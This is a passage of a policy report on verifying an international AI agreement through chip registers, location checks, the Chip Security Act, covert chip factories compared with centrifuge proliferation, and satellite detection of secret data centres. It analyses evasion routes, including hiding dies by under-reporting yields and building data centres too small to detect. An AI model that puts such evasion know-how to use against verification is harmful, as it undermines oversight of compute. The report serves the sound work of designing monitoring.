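Public trade records reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

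### Prosecutions and the TSMC-made dies

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men with diverting servers to China. Prosecutors say an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and they separately describe shipments to China worth at least $510 million in a few weeks of spring 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* ("United States investigates an alleged diversion of servers to China") warns against merging these two sums from the indictment. Prosecutors also allege the defendants deceived the people who came to check the equipment. None of the three has been convicted.

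The other cases are smaller. In October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, who allegedly helped send servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions a November 2025 indictment over chips that went through Thailand and Malaysia. Epoch counts 400 older A100 chips in that case. One of the few cases to have ended in a plea deal involved a company called Hao Global, and the deal indicates that 1,776 GPUs reached China. Taiwanese authorities have a case against nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and say that 74 of the servers reached China.

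Another large leak happened earlier in the supply chain. In 2024, engineers who took apart one of Huawei's AI processors found a logic die made by TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC had been making matching dies for another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. Outside estimates put the number of dies at two to three million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* says that much of Huawei's production in 2026 still depended on a stockpile of TSMC dies from before the controls tightened.

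TSMC's records presumably showed no dies missing. It knew how many it had made and who had ordered them, but it didn't know who would end up with them. The case also suggests that a register should begin before packaging. Huawei stockpiled these parts as dies, so a register that started at TSMC's packaging lines, where AI chips are easiest to count, would have missed them.

### What smuggling shows when no register exists

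Smuggling does not prove, as sceptics claim, that governments cannot keep track of chips, because no government has tried. Export controls require sellers to take care over who the buyer is, but nobody has to report where a chip is a year later. China has not agreed to the restrictions, and Epoch notes that selling restricted chips is legal there, so buyers there operate quite openly. An AI agreement that included China would make the trade illegal there too.

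One bad sign for a future register is that enforcement has been slow. Earthmade's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and the arrest came in October 2026. The Supermicro charges came about ten months after the shipments that prosecutors describe in most detail. Ten thousand H100s can finish a large training run in weeks, so a register that took as long to detect missing chips would usually be too late.

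The allegation that the defendants in the Supermicro case deceived auditors suggests that occasional checks by parties with a commercial interest in the sale are not enough. Inspectors would need to authenticate the hardware itself and arrive with little warning.

The largest difficulty is that any register would start with an unknown number of chips missing. If China joined an agreement, it would have to declare chips that its companies had acquired in breach of American law. Inspectors could not check that declaration against exporters' records, which would show those chips in Singapore or Malaysia. The low and high ends of Epoch's estimate of the smuggled total are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart, so China could understate its holdings by many times 10,000 and still give a plausible figure.

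Estimates of China's total computing power can be cross-checked to some extent. ChinaTalk worked from both supply and demand and arrived at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It estimated at the time that more than a third of this was rented abroad, which leaves up to about 1.8 million inside the country. Epoch's separate figures give a similar result. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes its estimate that Chinese companies legally held 1.16 million, and adding the smuggled 660,000 makes 1.82 million. This agreement gives some support to the total, but such estimates cannot show where a particular block of chips is.

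Finished AI models may also reveal which chips were used to train them. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz describes an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, of models published by Chinese companies. DePue argues that a model's internal numbers reflect the type of chip it was trained on, and that several leading Chinese models show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the method is reliable, it could show that a developer had used hardware it hadn't declared. It wouldn't show where the hardware was, and Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips in other countries.

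Governments also hope that people inside smuggling networks will inform on them. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House of Representatives had not yet voted on it when the report appeared. The nuclear record suggests that paying informants may work, since insiders and intelligence agencies exposed most of the hidden nuclear plants.

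### What a register would record

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations, and six would track production. Only three would inspect chip factories, and only two include measures to detect illegal trade, although a register's main weakness is that some chips are never registered.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work even for small numbers of chips. Each chip has its own record from the factory onwards, so the method doesn't depend on how large a group the chip later joins. However, stealing enough chips for a violation gets easier as the number needed falls. They leave out commercial and legal obstacles, and how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement, which may cause most of the difficulty.

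On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that moved the United States towards a partial register of AI chips. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* explains that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. Advanced chips bound for these countries or Brazil now need a licence. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The rule also stopped chip factories and packagers from approving advanced chips for Chinese designers by certifying the orders themselves.

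The rule also covers rented computing. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences, and the government treats a data centre as a possible violator if its operator won't answer questions about its customers. As written, the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

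An agreement would need more than a register of chip locations, because chips can be rented remotely. A chip in Malaysia can have the location and owner listed in the register while a company in Beijing uses it over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates in its latest model that roughly a fifth of China's computing power comes from rented chips abroad. An agreement that counted hardware by country would leave this share out of China's total. Recording each data centre's main customers would partly fix this.

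### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A register is only as accurate as its latest inspection, so several American politicians want chips that can report roughly where they are. Most designs rely on the speed of light. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

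$$d_{\max} = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. Signals in real cables travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and rarely go in a straight line, so an honest chip usually looks farther away than it is. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one as long as its key stays secret.

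This method shows whether a chip is in a forbidden country, which is what officials need to know to enforce export controls. It wouldn't identify the building, and it works only while the chip is switched on and connected. A chip in a secret data centre would stop replying. The authorities would learn that it was missing, which is more than they usually know now, but they would still have to find it.

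Nvidia announced software of this kind in December 2025. Data-centre operators can install it to monitor their own chips, and it can estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to reply to Nvidia's servers. Because installation is voluntary, the software helps honest owners prove where their chips are but does little to locate chips whose owners want to hide them.

### The Chip Security Act

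The Chip Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would require some form of checking for AI chip exports. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026. In December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, with few changes. The act had not become law at the time, but it probably will, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

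The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the Chip Security Act is looser than many descriptions of it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism could be hardware, software or periodic audits at the buyer's site. ZDNet Korea reports in *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* ("Chip Security Act passes US House Foreign Affairs Committee") that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the commerce secretary could waive some requirements if they harmed American competitiveness.

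Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and that an owner with warning could move the evidence. The IAEA's use of short-notice inspections supports this objection. The Commerce Department could still write stricter rules than the bill requires.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. His account is plausible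 given the software Nvidia already offers, but a mechanism that deters smugglers is much easier to build than one that would withstand a government with its own chip engineers.

For an AI agreement, the act's main limitation would be that it covers only chips that go abroad. Epoch's customs data indicate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. China would be very unlikely to accept a system that tracked exported chips but left most of its rival's chips uncounted.

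China has already objected to tracking. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls in Washington for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. The regulator's suspicion is understandable, because a chip that sends its location to an American company might also send other data or be disabled remotely.

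The two governments could avoid some of this distrust by having inspectors make random checks in person, as Baker proposes, because an inspector can examine a chip in a rack without the chip sending a signal to anyone.

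## Whether a country could make advanced chips outside the monitored supply chain

A government could get AI chips without TSMC by building a secret factory, or by developing a chip industry openly and refusing to let inspectors in. A secret factory looks infeasible for now, while China already has an open chip industry, but writers on AI often fail to distinguish the two possibilities.

### Building a chip factory in secret

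Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can make frontier AI chips in a covert factory today, because the factory would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to stay true for some years. They don't argue for this in detail, but public facts about chipmaking support their judgement.

The hardest item to get is the lithography machine. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine weighs well over 100 tonnes, and engineers from its maker, ASML, install and maintain it, so ASML knows where each one is. Chinese companies cannot buy EUV machines, so they use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. A wafer also goes through hundreds of other steps over several months, on machines for etching, coating, polishing and inspection that come mostly from a few specialised firms. A country would have to buy or copy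 all of these machines and hire experienced engineers without anyone noticing.

Even with every machine in place, a new factory produces mostly scrap at first. The share of dies that work is called the yield. If defects fall at random, a die of area *A* works with probability

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) gives an example. If a factory gets a 70 percent yield on a phone processor of 137 mm², it would get only 12 percent on an AI die of 800 mm². Manufacturers reduce *D* by making huge numbers of chips and tracing what went wrong. Huawei, for instance, plans to practise a new stacking method on several generations of phone chips before it uses the method in AI chips. A secret factory would have no phones to practise on.

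China has, however, kept parts of its chipmaking effort secret for quite a long time. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, they had finished it early that year, and it fills almost an entire factory floor. In July 2026, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the state-owned company behind China's new DUV machines as Aishengna, which had existed for almost three years and had about $1 billion of registered capital but no website. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about both projects earlier. Even if they did not, hiding a laboratory or a toolmaker is much easier than hiding a working factory and all its suppliers.

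Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert factories to become feasible as the compute threshold falls, because a smaller and simpler factory would then be enough. They add that such a factory would still be easier to find than a hidden data centre at the same threshold, so hidden data centres would become a problem for monitors first. They suggest tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips.

Their point about size is weaker than their point about complexity, because a violation would already take very little of a factory's output. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 and contains two dies of about 400 mm² each. Matching 10,000 H100s would take 20,000 chips and 40,000 working dies, or 50,000 if packaging ruins a fifth of them. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about 35 percent of dies this size would work, or roughly 50 per wafer, so the batch would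 need about 1,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which makes the batch about half a day's output.

A chip factory needs at least one of nearly every machine, however few chips it makes, so a covert factory would be almost as large if a violation took 1,000 H100s instead of 10,000. The lower threshold would help a covert builder mainly by making older, less advanced chips good enough.

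A government that already had a chip factory would find it much easier to under-report output than to build a second factory in secret. Low yields would help it hide good dies among the defective ones. In SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario, at most 20,000 wafers a month go to Ascend dies, enough for about 2.8 million dies, including defective ones. If the operator reported a yield one percentage point below the true one, it could record about 28,000 good dies a month as scrap. Two months of this would supply the 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors face the same problem with measurement error in a plutonium plant. At a chip factory, they could reduce it by counting and testing the scrap and by separately tracking memory, which the missing dies would also need.

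### What China's open industry produces

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's own output of 23 million H100 equivalents that year, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range.

Huawei's share of world production is smaller than its output as a percentage of Nvidia's, because Google and others also make AI chips. If Nvidia accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the total, Huawei accounts for 2 to 3 percent, or about 4 percent at the top of the range. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes about four-fifths of China's domestic AI compute, which would put China's share of world production at about 3 percent.

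The Council on Foreign Relations reached similar percentages in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, using what it considered very aggressive assumptions: that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. The 2025 assumption was double the highest public estimate at the time, but it matches Epoch's later estimate of Huawei's output. If Epoch is right, even the highest public estimate missed half of that output, although Huawei is one of the world's most closely watched companies.

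Epoch's projections for later years depend mostly on how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can get:

| Case | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 880,000 | under 4 percent |
| 2028, Chinese memory only | about 1 million | about 1 percent |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled memory | about 11 million | about 11 percent |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output |

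Epoch calls the smuggling case implausibly large and concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Catching up is what matters in a commercial race, but a monitor would care more about how many chips are missing from the register. Huawei's 2026 output alone would be enough for 88 violations of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and the optimistic figure for 2030 is almost as large as the world stock at the end of 2025.

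The chips would also have to be good enough for training. Epoch reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, but for running its models rather than training them. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, a few percent of world production is already enough for a very large training run.

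### Memory, yields and lithography

Memory is currently China's biggest constraint. Chinese companies' stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory once exceeded 10 million stacks, but Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million Ascend chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 probably use a slower, more ordinary kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled and smuggled memory.

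Even 240,000 may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, had yields of 20 to 30 percent on its most advanced type, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Huawei does sell chips with what it calls its own high-bandwidth memory, but it doesn't say who makes it.

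Prices also point to a shortage. In September 2026, the Russian outlet CNews relayed a Reuters report that Chinese AI chips had become 20 to 50 percent more expensive in two months, and that Chinese companies were buying foreign memory on the grey market. The shortage may ease because CXMT is building a packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Shanghai for at least $2.5 billion, which it aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

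SMIC can make the logic dies, but less efficiently than TSMC. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20 percent more. Huawei also shrank its dies from about 665 mm² to 400 mm², probably to get more working dies from each wafer. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a finished Ascend takes about eight months to make, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

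The Shenzhen EUV prototype could eventually remove this handicap. When Reuters reported on it, the machine generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. Beijing was aiming for chips by 2028, although according to Asia Times, the sources considered 2030 more realistic. In July 2026, Potkin still described the machine as years from production.

Aishengna's DUV machines are closer to use. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and to deliver them to customers including SMIC and CXMT. The machines need more testing and remain far behind ASML's. If they work, Chinese factories could expand without ASML's machines or service visits, and foreign governments would lose ASML's records as a source of information.

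Huawei also hopes to avoid needing better lithography by stacking layers of logic. It reports that this method, which it calls LogicFolding, raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 percent. The first AI chip to use it is due in 2030. Epoch notes that American export controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding the layers. Large AI dies will be harder to stack than phone chips, because they produce far more heat and both layers have to work.

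### What an open industry would mean for monitors

Chips from an industry like China's would be missing from the register, but outsiders could still learn a good deal about them. Geopolitechs relays a Financial Times report on three Huawei chip factories, so those factories are not secret. Analysts also buy chips and take them apart, which is how they found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites Huawei's Mate60 Pro phone as a product that American controls failed to prevent, and analysts learned how advanced its Chinese-made processor was by opening the phone. This method only works on products that are on sale, so it would miss chips that went straight from the factory to an army or intelligence agency.

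If China joined an agreement, inspectors could visit SMIC and CXMT as they could TSMC. They would have more factories to cover, and perhaps more trouble recognising the chips. Scher and colleagues propose identifying AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory. Epoch thinks half of Huawei's 2026 chips don't have any, but Tom's Hardware says a card based on one of those chips has 112 GB of it.

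If China stayed out of a monitoring agreement, other governments could only estimate its chip output. The top of Epoch's range for 2026 is about 500,000 H100-equivalents above its central estimate. The treaty notes for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest banning all new AI chips if monitoring production or preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Inspectors would still have to check what factories were making, and the ban wouldn't bind a country that hadn't signed.

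### How uranium enrichment spread

At first, only a few states could enrich uranium, and the early American effort used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, according to Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year needed a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

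These figures come from *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) by Kemp, a former science adviser to the State Department. Kemp studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment. Kemp argues that centrifuge technology stayed the same while ordinary industry improved, so that by the 1980s access to the technology no longer held states back. He considers secret centrifuge plants enormously difficult to detect and thinks governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons.

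*Nth Power Evaluation*, a secret study by Levin, Powers and Von Halle for the Atomic Energy Commission, gave American officials an early warning of this. It ranked countries by their industrial ability to build a centrifuge plant, openly or in secret. It concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build, as quoted by the National Security Archive, which published the declassified study. Even a relatively underdeveloped country could build one, though it would need foreign help to do it quickly.

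Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s, later supplied such help. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes him walking through the centrifuge plant at Almelo with a notebook. Security was so relaxed that workers without full clearance regularly passed through the building. A secrecy understanding on centrifuges had been in effect since 1960, as the National Security Archive notes, but Khan still took the technology to Pakistan. He later sold parts and designs abroad. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

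The experience of Khan's customers complicates Kemp's argument, because it shows that a technology within a country's reach can still take many years to master. Libya bought designs and large numbers of parts but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Iran took about two decades to enrich uranium on any scale.

Lasers could make enrichment plants even smaller. A finely tuned laser acts on uranium-235 and leaves uranium-238 almost untouched, so one pass can separate far more than one centrifuge does. In 2000, South Korean scientists enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium this way, some of it to 77 percent, and their government did not tell the IAEA until 2004. No state is publicly known to have made enough material for a bomb with lasers, and companies have spent decades trying to commercialise the method. An inspector looking for a secret enrichment plant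 would still mainly expect to find centrifuges.

### Whether chipmaking could follow

Centrifuges spread partly because small plants are practical. The operator can add identical machines until there are enough. Chipmaking, by contrast, has moved towards larger factories with more kinds of machine, and no one has found a way to make advanced chips in a small plant.

Know-how has leaked from both industries. Former ASML engineers helped build the Shenzhen prototype by copying the company's machines, much as Khan copied the centrifuges at Almelo. But the Chinese effort involves thousands of engineers and an entire national industry, whereas Khan's network could get centrifuge parts made in ordinary workshops in several countries.

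Kemp's point about ordinary industry catching up with an old technology may still apply to chips. Epoch expects Huawei to remain three or four years behind Nvidia because Nvidia keeps improving, but a monitor's threshold does not rise with Nvidia's products. If a violation requires only chips as good as the H100 of 2022, it will become easier as factories and machines improve, however far ahead Nvidia is by then. China already makes chips about half as fast as the H100. Other countries might follow if China began exporting its lithography machines, as Khan exported centrifuge parts.

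Purchases could give some warning of a secret factory. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Indicators of Clandestine Production of Highly Enriched Uranium Using Gas Centrifuges* lists items that may reveal a hidden enrichment programme, such as special steel, magnets, vacuum valves and precision machine tools. A similar list for chips might include lithography lenses, light-sensitive coatings and wafer-bonding machines. Public accounts reveal some of these sales. China's share of sales at Besi, which makes bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter, according to Epoch. But EV Group, another important supplier, is private and publishes no accounts. Foreign sales records also become less useful as a country learns to make its own machines.

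Outsiders could more easily see an open industry becoming independent than a secret one. The signs would be CXMT selling high-bandwidth memory in volume, SMIC running production on Aishengna's machines, and a Chinese EUV machine making chips that outsiders could buy and examine. Public reports up to late November 2026 describe preparations for all three, but none had happened. A new process that let a small plant make useful AI chips with common equipment would be a greater danger to monitoring, and its inventors might have good reason to keep it secret.

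## Whether a secret data centre would be found

Chips missing from a register can't be used until somebody installs and powers them, so a monitor that has lost track of chips can look for the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this search would be the first part of a monitoring system to fail as the compute threshold fell. Tracking new chips and checking known ones both start from recorded hardware, whereas the search is for sites that nobody has reported.

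### What gives a data centre away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by a combination of three features: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators beside the building, and an electrical substation close by. In China the substation often has its own building, but the cables coming out are still visible. A warehouse or factory might have one of these features but would rarely have all three on the same scale.

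Construction is also visible. Free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, though they are too coarse to show cooling fans. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, so an observer would have plenty of time to notice one that size.

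Much of the best information comes from paperwork. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit gives their number and size. Applications sometimes include blueprints and the owner's name.

Deliveries and staff can also reveal a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a later paper by Baker and colleagues, points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records may show where someone is building one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data in the same way. Every large site also has builders, electricians and engineers who might talk about it. The 2024 paper describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because of the heat they give off. Like electricity records, though, infrared imaging shows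 that a building uses a lot of power but not what for.

Sources of evidence differ in how much help they need from the government under suspicion. Satellites need none. Aircraft take sharper pictures, and from an angle, but a government can close its airspace. Electricity records require the utility's cooperation and don't cover power a site generates itself. Permits help only where an authority publishes them. Sensors for noise or vibration have to be near the suspected building, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion. They expect little from intercepted communications, because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building. If the government itself is hiding the data centre, other states have to rely mainly on satellites, spies and informants.

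### Epoch AI's map of the largest sites

The most thorough public attempt to locate AI data centres began in November 2025, when Epoch AI published a database of 13 large American sites. These sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered worldwide, a share Epoch put at about 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten quote that share alongside a later world total of 20.2 million, but 2.5 million is 12 percent of that total.

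Both figures are now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated coverage at 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. A research group without legal powers has therefore roughly tripled its coverage in 13 months, while the world's total AI compute also grew quickly.

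Epoch usually begins with a tip from a company announcement, a news report, a commercial database or social media, then looks for the site in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, it also found Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about.

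Epoch estimates a site's power by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. At a Google building in Omaha it found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates of computing power consumption to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size.

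The method also works in China, at least for a site whose owner has disclosed details about it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power to run them. The estimate combines satellite images and the cooling model with Huawei's disclosures and what is known about the chips.

The owners of these data centres were not trying to hide them, so none of this shows whether a secret one would be found. Nor is the missing 54 percent the share that escapes detection, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and began with the United States. Epoch accepts that some data centres are too obscure for it to hear about, and that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. Governments have better satellites and can pay spies.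 Even commercial analysts may know more than the public does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis has a satellite-based model of data centres, which it sells to companies and does not publish.

### A classifier that missed four small sites

A search that starts from tips will miss a site that nobody mentions. The alternative, examining every building in a region, requires software. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published Data Center Classifier, a program designed to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. They base on this result their estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

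Only four sites were below 10 megawatts. Their capacities were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. If a classifier has a chance *p* of recognising a small site, the chance that it misses all four is (1 − *p*)⁴, which is one in sixteen for a classifier that recognises half of all small sites. The result therefore makes it unlikely that the classifier is good at finding small sites, but it could still find quite a few. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

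Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites above 10 megawatts the program examined, or how often it mistook another building for a data centre. The error rate matters because a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms for every million buildings it examined, and somebody would have to check them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure depends on a single piece of open research, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest site that could be found.

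### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten also give a physical argument for their figure. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Removing that much heat normally takes an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A large array next to such a small building would look odd, because in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

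That 3 percent is still a lot of buildings, since the country has several million. The size of the array would stand out, because small commercial buildings usually have a compact unit on the roof.

Smaller sites blend in with ordinary buildings. The table below follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. The data centre counts are worldwide estimates from 2023 by Pilz and Heim, who thought they had probably missed some, particularly in China.

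| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | What else draws similar power | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Very large arrays of towers or chillers | Part of the group in the next row | Yes |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres of 10 MW or more; also cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills | Mostly |
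| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Fewer than 30,000 data centres; also large hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Much harder |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of 100 kW or more; also millions of mid-sized businesses | No, by physical signs alone |

Electricity use alone cannot identify an AI site, even among the large sites in the upper rows of the table, because cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power. American officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Checking both electricity use and appearance from above leaves fewer candidates than checking only one, since a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual electricity bill. Neither check works for the smallest sites in the table. A hundred H100-equivalents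 fit in a 12-metre container with air conditioners of a kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

Epoch's observations suggest that cooling equipment is a less reliable sign than the table implies. Large sites can also use air-cooled chillers, as OpenAI's site at Abilene does, in long rows. More seriously, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, probably equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s. That puts some of these sites well above the size at which cooling equipment is supposed to reveal them. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space.

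The power needed also depends on the type of chip. Abilene now has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts, so 10,000 H100-equivalents there need about 8 megawatts. At Horinger, which uses Huawei's less efficient chips, the same computing speed takes 21 megawatts. A secret cluster of Huawei chips would therefore be easier to find than an equally fast one with the latest Nvidia chips, and a cluster of any given speed will become harder to find as chips become more efficient.

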